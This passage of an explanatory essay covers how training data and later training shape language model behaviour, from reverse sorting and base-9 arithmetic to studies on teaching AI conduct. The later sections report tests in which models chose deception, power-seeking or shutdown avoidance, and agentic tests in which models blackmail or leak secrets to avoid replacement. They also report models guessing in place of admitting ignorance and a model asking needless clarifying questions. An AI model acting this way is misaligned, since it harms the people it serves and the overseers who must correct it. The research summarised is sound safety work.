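Sorting provides the best control for the difficulty of working backward. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting and 32% on the reverse. Ascending and descending order are much closer in frequency, and GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which suggests that working backward was not in itself the problem.

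The team mostly asked GPT-4 for answers without having it write out its working. They say that other prompts could raise the scores considerably, and that they were comparing easy and hard cases rather than claiming that GPT-4 was incapable of the hard ones.

### A model trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering. On shift ciphers, o1 did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still fell from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely.

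The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. On acronyms, for example, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was likely, but did worse with 12 when it was less likely. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, despite almost equal accuracy.

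The team suggests adding components that don't depend on probability, such as a tool that runs Python code, which many assistants now have. A short program decodes "owl" as reliably as "own".

### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 familiar tasks and compared the results with those for the usual versions. One altered task was adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base, such as base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. The last digit is therefore 3, and we carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63, compared with 62 in base 10.

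The prompt named the base and listed its digits. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Naming the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

The last column shows whether GPT-4 understood the instruction. It could usually name the next number in base 9, which requires knowing when to carry, yet it got most of the additions wrong. GPT-4 did better with bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than with 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10 because its sums tend to have more digits, but that can't account for a gap this large.

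Worked examples helped much more than an instruction to reason step by step. They required no new training and, like the clock diagrams, demonstrated what a description failed to convey. But they also spelled out the method, so their success doesn't prove that GPT-4 could have found it on its own.

In another of the 11 tasks, GPT-4 wrote code to draw everyday objects upright or upside down, without using ready-made commands for turning a picture. The researchers flipped the upside-down drawings back, and people judged whether they showed the right object. The success rate fell from about 90% to 45% for objects with a normal way up, but only from 72% to 69% for objects without one. The difficulty therefore came mainly from objects with a usual orientation rather than from drawing upside down in general. As a check similar to the one in arithmetic, the researchers also requested an extra line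 at the top of the picture. With a house and a penguin, GPT-4 turned the line as instructed but left the object upright.

### Quotations and puzzles with a familiar answer

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, the "memo trap", the model must give a famous quotation a different ending. For example, it might be given the words "Absence makes the heart grow" and told to end the quotation with "heavy". The instruction is easy to follow, but the usual ending is "fonder".

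*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) lists four likely causes of larger models doing worse on some tasks. One is a tendency to repeat memorized text instead of following instructions. A larger model can memorize more quotations and assign a higher probability to their usual endings. If its ability to follow instructions doesn't improve as much, it will do worse than a smaller model when asked to end a quotation differently.

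*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that this trend reversed on six of the contest's eleven tasks, where performance fell with size at first but rose again in still larger models. When the prompt included one worked example, none of the eleven tasks showed a steady decline.

In a similar test, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 puzzles that are common on the internet and changed each just enough to make the answer obvious (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*).

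One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both change to the third color. The question is whether they can all end up the same color, and the answer is no. Each meeting reduces two of the counts by 1 and increases the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For only one color to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of 3, but the differences here are 2, 2 and 4.

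The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the same as the number of yellow ones. It can be solved just by having each purple chameleon meet a yellow one. After those 15 meetings, all the chameleons are maroon.

Models did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the altered puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had the smallest drop, from 87.6% to 74.2%. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also made a disguised version with the same logic as the altered one but a different story. The chameleons became supporters of three football clubs, for example. These are some of the results for that subset:

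| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better when the puzzle was disguised. They could often handle the easy logic, but familiar wording led them to the famous answer. Similarly, vision-language models counted the legs in pictures of five-legged animals more accurately when the background was removed.

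The written solutions support this explanation. Graders found material from the original puzzle or its solution in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to altered puzzles. In 22 of those 38, o1 reproduced nearly the entire original solution and gave a wrong answer. It correctly answered the puzzle about the 15 purple chameleons, but it adapted the original proof and never mentioned the simple pairing.

Some of these errors have a reasonable defense. A puzzle that differs from a famous one by two characters looks like a misprint, so a helpful assistant might answer the question the user probably meant. But it should then mention the discrepancy, and Malek and colleagues found that some solutions ignored it.

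### Results from 2026

All of these scores are out of date, since even the best models in the table are from 2025 or earlier. There is less evidence about current models than one might expect, given how simple the tests are.

The closest match is *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), which compares language models with people on popular riddles and on similar-looking questions that have a literal answer. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models did better than people on the real riddles but worse on the altered ones. A person who has never heard the original has an advantage on the altered version, because they have no memorized answer to get in the way.

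*The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) tested six leading models on the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 came first and Claude Opus 4.7 second, but all six were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the consequences follow more stable rules. The test is only loosely related to base-9 addition, since its questions are open-ended and would be difficult even without a familiar version to compete with.

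A transcript in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows that a model can work out the right digits and still revert to a default answer at the end. The researchers asked a small reasoning model, DS-LLaMA-8B, to add 66 and 50 in base 7. It correctly found 6 for the last digit, then added 6 and 5 to get eleven, which it recognized as one seven with 4 left over. Those steps give 146, but the model answered 116, the ordinary base-10 sum. A single transcript from a small model doesn't show how often this happens.

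There seem to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on base-9 addition, shift ciphers or the memo trap. These models would probably do very well, especially if they can reason at length or run code. The gap on altered puzzles was already much smaller for o3 than for GPT-4o. A good new test would use unfamiliar alterations, because the chameleon, cipher and cowboy examples are now in papers that developers can train on.

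### Instructions that go against later training

After the main training run, developers train a language model further on example answers and on judgments about which answers are better. This creates habits that the model may not have had before. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can follow instructions that go against such habits.

They began with the conventions that people follow when they write example answers for training, such as correct spelling, tidy lists and well-commented code. They then reversed these conventions to produce eight types of task:

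- Question correction. The question is faulty, and the model should notice. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their total for 20 days from four options. The correct total is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519.
- Intentional textual flaws. The model must write three sentences with one, two and three typing errors, for example.
- Code without comments. The code must work but contain no explanatory notes.
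- Unconventional formatting. An example is ten pieces of advice with no list and no separate paragraphs.
- Deliberately incorrect answers. The model might have to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right.
- Instructional induction. The problem resembles a classic one, which may prompt the classic solution even when it doesn't fit.
- Mid-turn instruction modification. The instructions change partway through a long prompt.
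- Counterfactual answering. The model has to answer from premises that contradict the facts.

The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models graded the answers, and the researchers adjusted the grading until it matched experts' scores 98% of the time on a set of sample answers. These are some of the English scores, out of 100:

| Model | Overall | Question correction | Textual flaws | Formatting | Incorrect answers |
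|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 75.7 | 56.7 | 88.4 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 53.3 | 78.3 | 56.6 | 86.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 67.2 | 29.6 | 83.7 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 54.2 | 5.9 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 45.0 | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (instruct) | 40.3 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

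The instruct version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval, an established test of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on this test. A model that follows common instructions well evidently may not do as well with strange ones.

Models that reason before answering did better overall. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B beat the instruct version by 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese. The two versions were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the only cause. But ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, which can reason or answer directly, also scored highest when it reasoned.

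Question correction was a large exception to the averages. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 5.9 on it, while the instruct version scored 34.8, and the smaller Qwen3-30B showed the same reversal. Reasoning training often uses problems that have a correct answer, so it could make a model more likely to choose an option even when all are wrong. This is a guess, and o3 and GPT-5 did fairly well on these questions despite being reasoning models.

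Question correction also differs from the other tasks because the prompt never mentions that the options are wrong. A model that picks one is following its default without disobeying any instruction, whereas a perfectly spelled reply to an explicit request for three typing errors is an override failure.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to conventions in the later training data. They know these conventions well from working with the people who write the examples, but they didn't compare models trained with and without them, so this is a hypothesis. The results for code without comments fit this explanation only partly. Every model scored at least 61 on those questions in English, and the instruct version of Qwen3-235B, which did badly elsewhere, scored 85. Programmers have published plenty of code without comments, so the training data probably included many examples, even if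 later training discouraged leaving comments out. Answers with exactly five mistakes, by contrast, are rare at every stage of training.

### ChatGPT's em dashes

The best-known habit of this kind is ChatGPT's use of em dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence. Users complained that it overused them, even after they asked it to stop. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would comply if users put the request in their custom instructions, a setting that applies to all their conversations.

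The announcement was about what ChatGPT does when a user asks for no em dashes. Altman didn't promise that it would use fewer by default.

Rarity in human writing is a poor explanation for why models use em dashes when asked not to. Most sentences that people write contain no em dash, and many emails, articles and web pages have none. A model trained only to predict human text would have seen an enormous number of examples of the requested style.

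Later training could have given ChatGPT its habit of using em dashes even if nobody wanted it. In Rapidata's experiment with wine glasses, judges repeatedly chose the fuller of two glasses, and the model's glasses became fuller. If people who compare ChatGPT's answers slightly prefer polished prose, and the polished answers contain more em dashes, training on their choices would make em dashes more common even if no judge considered punctuation. Edited books in the main training data may also have contributed, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an explanation of the habit.

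A ban on a punctuation mark is also harder to obey than it looks, because a single slip breaks it. If an instruction cut the chance of an em dash to 1% per sentence, a reply of 50 sentences would still contain at least one about 40% of the time. A user would conclude that ChatGPT had ignored the request, even though the request had prevented nearly all the em dashes. Some requests for pictures have the same problem. All three clocks in Cazzaniga's pictures had to be right, for example, but a long reply gives a model many more chances to fail.

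### A minute that nobody chose

Programmers often need an example date and time, and any value will do. Iain (2026), in *Why is 2024-01-15T10:30:00Z in 138,000 GitHub files?*, found that 10:30 on January 15, 2024 appears in about 138,000 files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The same time one day earlier appears in 777 files, and one day later in 2,004. Midnight on January 1, 2024 is even more common, at 305,000, but people have an obvious reason to choose the start of a year.

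Iain traced the history of 180 files that contain the January 15 timestamp. The earliest copy was from January 20, 2025, so none dated from 2024, when the timestamp would have been a natural choice for a recent date. This makes it unlikely that everyone copied an old manual.

He then searched about half a million language model answers from LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, excluding timestamps that users had supplied. He found no cases of this timestamp in answers from mid-2024 and four in a collection from 2025, all from Claude 4 models. That is a small number, and the earliest copy on GitHub is several months older than Claude 4, so something else must have produced it first. Other models repeat different timestamps. When Gemini 2.5 made up a timestamp, it used 10:30 on October 27, 2023 in 21 of 75 answers.

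Writing January 15 is a default and not an override failure, because the users had left the date open. It would be an override failure if a model kept writing January 15 after a user had specified another date. The default date is also easy to change. When Iain asked Claude Code and Codex, two coding assistants that receive the current date, for examples with timestamps, every example had that day's date. The time of day was more persistent, since Codex still set an order at exactly 10:30.

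Even a harmless default can mislead people once it appears outside the conversation. One of GitHub's own test projects regularly posts a message that gives the January 15 timestamp as the current time and says a tool "successfully retrieved" it. The message is a prewritten example, and no tool has retrieved anything.

Advertisers first chose to show clocks at 10:10, and image models learned it from their photographs. The January timestamp seems instead to have spread from models into files that people publish, where later models can learn it. Among web apps that models wrote in July 2026, it appeared twice in the work of Claude Haiku 4.5 and also in apps by two other developers' models, Qwen 3.5 and Laguna. Iain couldn't tell whether those two had learned it from Claude's answers or from the copies on GitHub.

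## Teaching an assistant conduct that few texts describe

Developers want AI assistants to admit when they don't know an answer, accept correction or shutdown, and behave well when someone threatens their goals, but people seldom write about such conduct. People who can't answer a question on a web forum mostly don't reply, and an encyclopedia article about a person with no known birthday usually omits the birthday. Fiction about computers seldom shows one letting its owners switch it off, because that doesn't make for much plot. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000, probably the best-known fictional computer, kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it.

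If most of the AIs described in a language model's training text resist their owners, the model may lean toward resistance when it writes as an AI, and a rule in a prompt or rulebook may not be enough to overcome that tendency. Conversely, Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that values common in the training text may be easier to teach robustly, because later training only has to point to something the model already represents in detail.

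Nobody seems to have counted how rare such conduct is in training data, and the claim that it is rare is less certain than it was for clocks. Scientists admit ignorance in their papers, and many characters in novels keep their integrity under pressure. But people rarely write "I don't know" where an answer would go, and writers rarely make the character with integrity an AI. It isn't clear that a model needs examples about AI in particular, but researchers can test this by changing its training data.

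### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch that differed only in their text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and read about 500 billion tokens of web text, then about 50 billion more in midtraining, a later stage with better text that comes before a model learns to act as an assistant. These were the four versions:

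- Unfiltered. The text included the web's usual discussion of AI.
- Filtered. Software removed documents about AI and about sinister nonhuman minds, which came to 9% of the main training text, and filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
- Bad examples added. About 1% of the text consisted of new documents in which AIs choose harmful actions.
- Good examples added. The same share consisted of documents in which AIs choose well in similar situations.

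Other language models wrote the new documents in the style of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. The good examples often show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the AI's own. The researchers call the second choice misaligned, as they do choices to deceive people, seek power or avoid shutdown. They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts, and the new documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no new documents covered those. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

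| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

This is much better evidence about cause than we have for the wine glass, because the researchers controlled the training text. The model with good examples was trained on about 2,800 relevant documents for each article question, so its 9% there could mostly reflect memorized right answers. Its 6% on the textbook questions is harder to explain this way, although those questions had the same format and similar subjects.

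The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice. It seems the model had no settled expectation of what an AI would do, and the good examples supplied one. The average could hide strong leanings in opposite directions on different questions, but it is not evidence of a prior for bad conduct as strong as some image models' prior for 10:10. Existing discussion of AI does seem to do some harm, since removing it lowered the rate to 31%. But the lack of good examples seems to matter more than the presence of bad ones, because adding good examples helped far more than filtering, and doing both gave about the same result as adding good examples alone.

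Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Ordinary assistant training and a general instruction to behave well were therefore not enough for the unfiltered model. This partly supports the argument from rare texts, but the instruction was vague and the model was small. The safety examples in the further training also mainly covered harmful requests from users and hardly covered deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

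After the further training, the model with bad examples was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, which is hard to explain. The researchers suggest that training on examples of bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target. The timing of the good examples mattered less than one might expect. The misalignment rate after further training was 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1% of the initial training, and 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

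The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe answers starts to behave badly in general. The study's main limitations are that it used two-option questions rather than real tasks, trained each model only once, and did not include the reasoning training that leading developers now use.

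### Does later training remove the problem?

If developers can train good conduct into a finished model, it may not matter what the model was trained on earlier. The best evidence for this view is *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice's good documents, one on 230,000 of the bad ones and one on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, coding and related questions.

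On Tice's questions, the three versions ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than Tice had found and all three behaved better. On seven more realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents mostly gave similar results. Both did at least as well as no documents, perhaps because training on text about AI misconduct of any kind makes the subject more salient to the model. On agent tests, where the model used tools to work through a task, the three versions averaged about the same. Further reasoning training changed the chat and agent results more than the documents did.

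The reasoning training contained no safety examples, yet it had a larger effect than 340 million tokens of text about how AIs behave. This suggests that the prior from such texts is fairly weak, at least in a model of this kind. The researchers call the results preliminary. They tried only one set of documents, inserted at one stage, and are still interested in other versions of the method.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that later training can also undo good conduct. They invented a harbor where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest runs that year. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 example assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the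 one the charter favored. When the charter later favored a different crew from the cheapest one, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The team then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew instead of the one the charter called for. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on examples of profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. That fell to 46% when 2% of its examples favored the charter.

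The 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because they were the only examples that distinguished the two motives. The other 8,028 were consistent with either, so the model had no direct evidence against putting price first. The result is still worrying for developers, whose training data surely contains some examples that reward the wrong thing. But it comes from an artificial setting, mostly with one training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that the leading companies may have better methods.

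Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained a small Claude model on documents about the company's guidelines for Claude, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training strengthens those that score well. The benefit of the documents survived, and the final model was better than one trained only with reinforcement learning.

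These results are fairly compatible, because the later training differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's training covered mathematics and code, which are largely unrelated to the documents, and the documents' effect mostly faded. In the harbor case, a few examples pushed the other way and overrode the documents. This pattern is tentative because the studies used different models and documents, but it suggests that documents about good conduct can support later training and are a poor substitute for it.

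### Writing down the conduct and the reasons

The leading developers now publish long descriptions of how their assistants should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior, plays a crucial role in training. It gives reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants, in the hope that Claude will apply those reasons where no rule fits.

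OpenAI's equivalent, its Model Spec, now covers both of the rare kinds of conduct. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, reorganized it around five values and put more weight on judgment in situations that instructions don't address. Under honesty, models should be truthful about what they are uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any sign that they are misaligned.

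Writing them down doesn't make a model do them. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples are too easy because several considerations favor the same answer. That could matter if OpenAI trains on similar examples. The harbor clerk's 8,028 neutral cases had the same defect, since they showed the right choice without showing why it was right.

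In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed how explanations can settle that question. They first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining why an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed the preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

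The same team then tried the method on agentic misalignment, a test in which an AI agent reads a company's email, learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking secrets. Their guidance explained why fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The team trained the models first on documents about this guidance, then on simple conversations that followed it. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, resulted in rates of 48% and 14%.

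However, that alternative caught up on Qwen3-32B when the researchers used far more conversations, up to 80,000. The documents made training much more efficient, but the model didn't need them when it had enough examples. This further supports the view that later training can solve the problem, at least on a test this easy.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a rulebook with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the reasons worked better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify something harmful. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with only the five rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the reasons.

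Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 also benefited from training on responses that gave reasons. They began with about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical, in situations much like those in the test. Training on these examples reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then had the assistant write its responses under extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the choice instead of just avoiding the bad option, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

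Conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better still. Three million tokens of them did as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, with a misconduct rate of about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. The reasons given in the responses may help, or careful responses of any kind may, and the experiments don't fully separate the two explanations.

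The team also tried writing more of the rare texts. A large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. This fits the idea that a model's expectations of AI characters affect its conduct, though 19% would still be alarming in a real assistant.

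Descriptions without demonstrations seem to work much less well. The harbor charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of them in the final training. For the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 19% of the time without documents about the charter and 53% of the time after training on them. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the documents raised compliance only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses but didn't show a clerk applying them. In another experiment, the training documents described a fictional programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons. Further training that demonstrated some of the language's rules made the models follow the other rules less often than before.

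This is difficult for developers because the conduct they care about most includes responses to situations they haven't thought of and so can't demonstrate.

### "I don't know"

A rival explanation for why assistants seldom admit ignorance is that training and testing reward guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Under this scoring, guessing is the better strategy whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

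A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score from guessing = p − c × (1 − p)

This is greater than zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the established tests to change their scoring, because adding a few new tests of honesty would leave the incentive in place. Human ratings may have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident answers, so a fluent made-up answer can score higher than an honest admission of uncertainty.

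Rewards can't be the whole explanation, since models make things up even before they are trained with rewards. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. If an obscure person's birthday appears once in the training text, the model can't work it out from any pattern. It has learned that a date comes after "was born on", so it supplies a date. The scarcity of written admissions of ignorance probably does contribute here, because people who don't know the date rarely begin that sentence.

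To test which cause matters more in finished assistants, researchers could vary one and hold the other fixed. They could keep the training text the same and penalize wrong answers during reinforcement learning. If the model then abstained much more on questions it would get wrong, but not much more on the rest, the old reward was a large part of the problem. They could also keep the old reward and add many texts in which people and AIs admit ignorance. If the scarcity of such texts is the main cause, adding them should work just as well as changing the reward. More simply, researchers could compare a model before and after its reward-based training. If it admits ignorance less often afterward, the reward is suppressing something the model could already do.

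The first experiment has the same limitation as Rapidata's training on wine glasses, which needed some glasses to be fuller than others. If the model almost never says "I don't know", the new reward has few such answers to reinforce, and a failure could be mistaken for evidence that scarce text is the cause. Training the model on a few hundred written examples first would probably solve this. No published experiment seems to vary both the text and the reward.

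For current assistants, the training reward seems a more likely cause of failures to admit ignorance than a scarcity of examples. Assistants readily say they don't know how many coins are in the user's pocket, so they can already make such admissions, and developers can write as many more examples as they like. Judging when to admit ignorance is still difficult. A model that can't tell its false beliefs from its true ones will state both with confidence, regardless of what text it was trained on or how developers score its answers.

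This kind of training can also easily overshoot. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team described an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but nearly all ended in a request for clarification, and the model began asking for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A model trained only on questions it can't answer would presumably learn to say it doesn't know even when it does. The training needs plenty of questions that the model should simply answer.

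### How this differs from the wine glass

DALL-E 3 could not produce a full wine glass even when users asked for one, but assistants can usually produce the conduct in this section on request. If a user asks an assistant to write a scene in which an AI calmly accepts shutdown, or to explain why an AI should accept it, the assistant will do so competently. The model receives the words of the request and can produce what they describe, so the comparison with image models does not hold for explicit requests, where image models fail most obviously.

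The hard part is getting an assistant to behave well when nobody has asked it to. In the blackmail tests, no user tells the model to do so at the crucial moment, and it has to recognize from a pile of emails that it faces an ethical choice. Some of its instructions may push it toward blackmail by giving it a strong goal that its replacement would threaten. In the terms used for pictures, blackmail is more often a bad default than an override failure, unless the developer's rulebook counts as a standing request.

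A model's knowledge of the rules is therefore weak evidence that it will follow them. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits they were supposed to have before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. The harbor clerk that had switched to the cheapest crew still recited and endorsed the charter when asked about it. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew. An image model that could describe a full glass but drew a half-full one would be a closer parallel than DALL-E 3's failure alone. Davis saw something similar when ChatGPT explained the effect of removing a violin's bridge but still drew the bridge.

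Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail mainly because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. On their account, when a test looked unlike that training, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AIs from earlier texts. As evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was tied to the Claude character.

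Adding unneeded tools to the training conversations produced a small but significant improvement. This supports the view that later training can fix the problem if it is varied enough. But training on situations like those in a test can hide a failure without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate there was near zero. Yet in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

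Someone who wants a picture of a full wine glass can generate ten and keep the best. But an agent with access to a company's email has to behave well every time, because deleting a bad attempt doesn't undo a leak. Opus 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but its developers still say they can't rule out situations in which it would take harmful action on its own.
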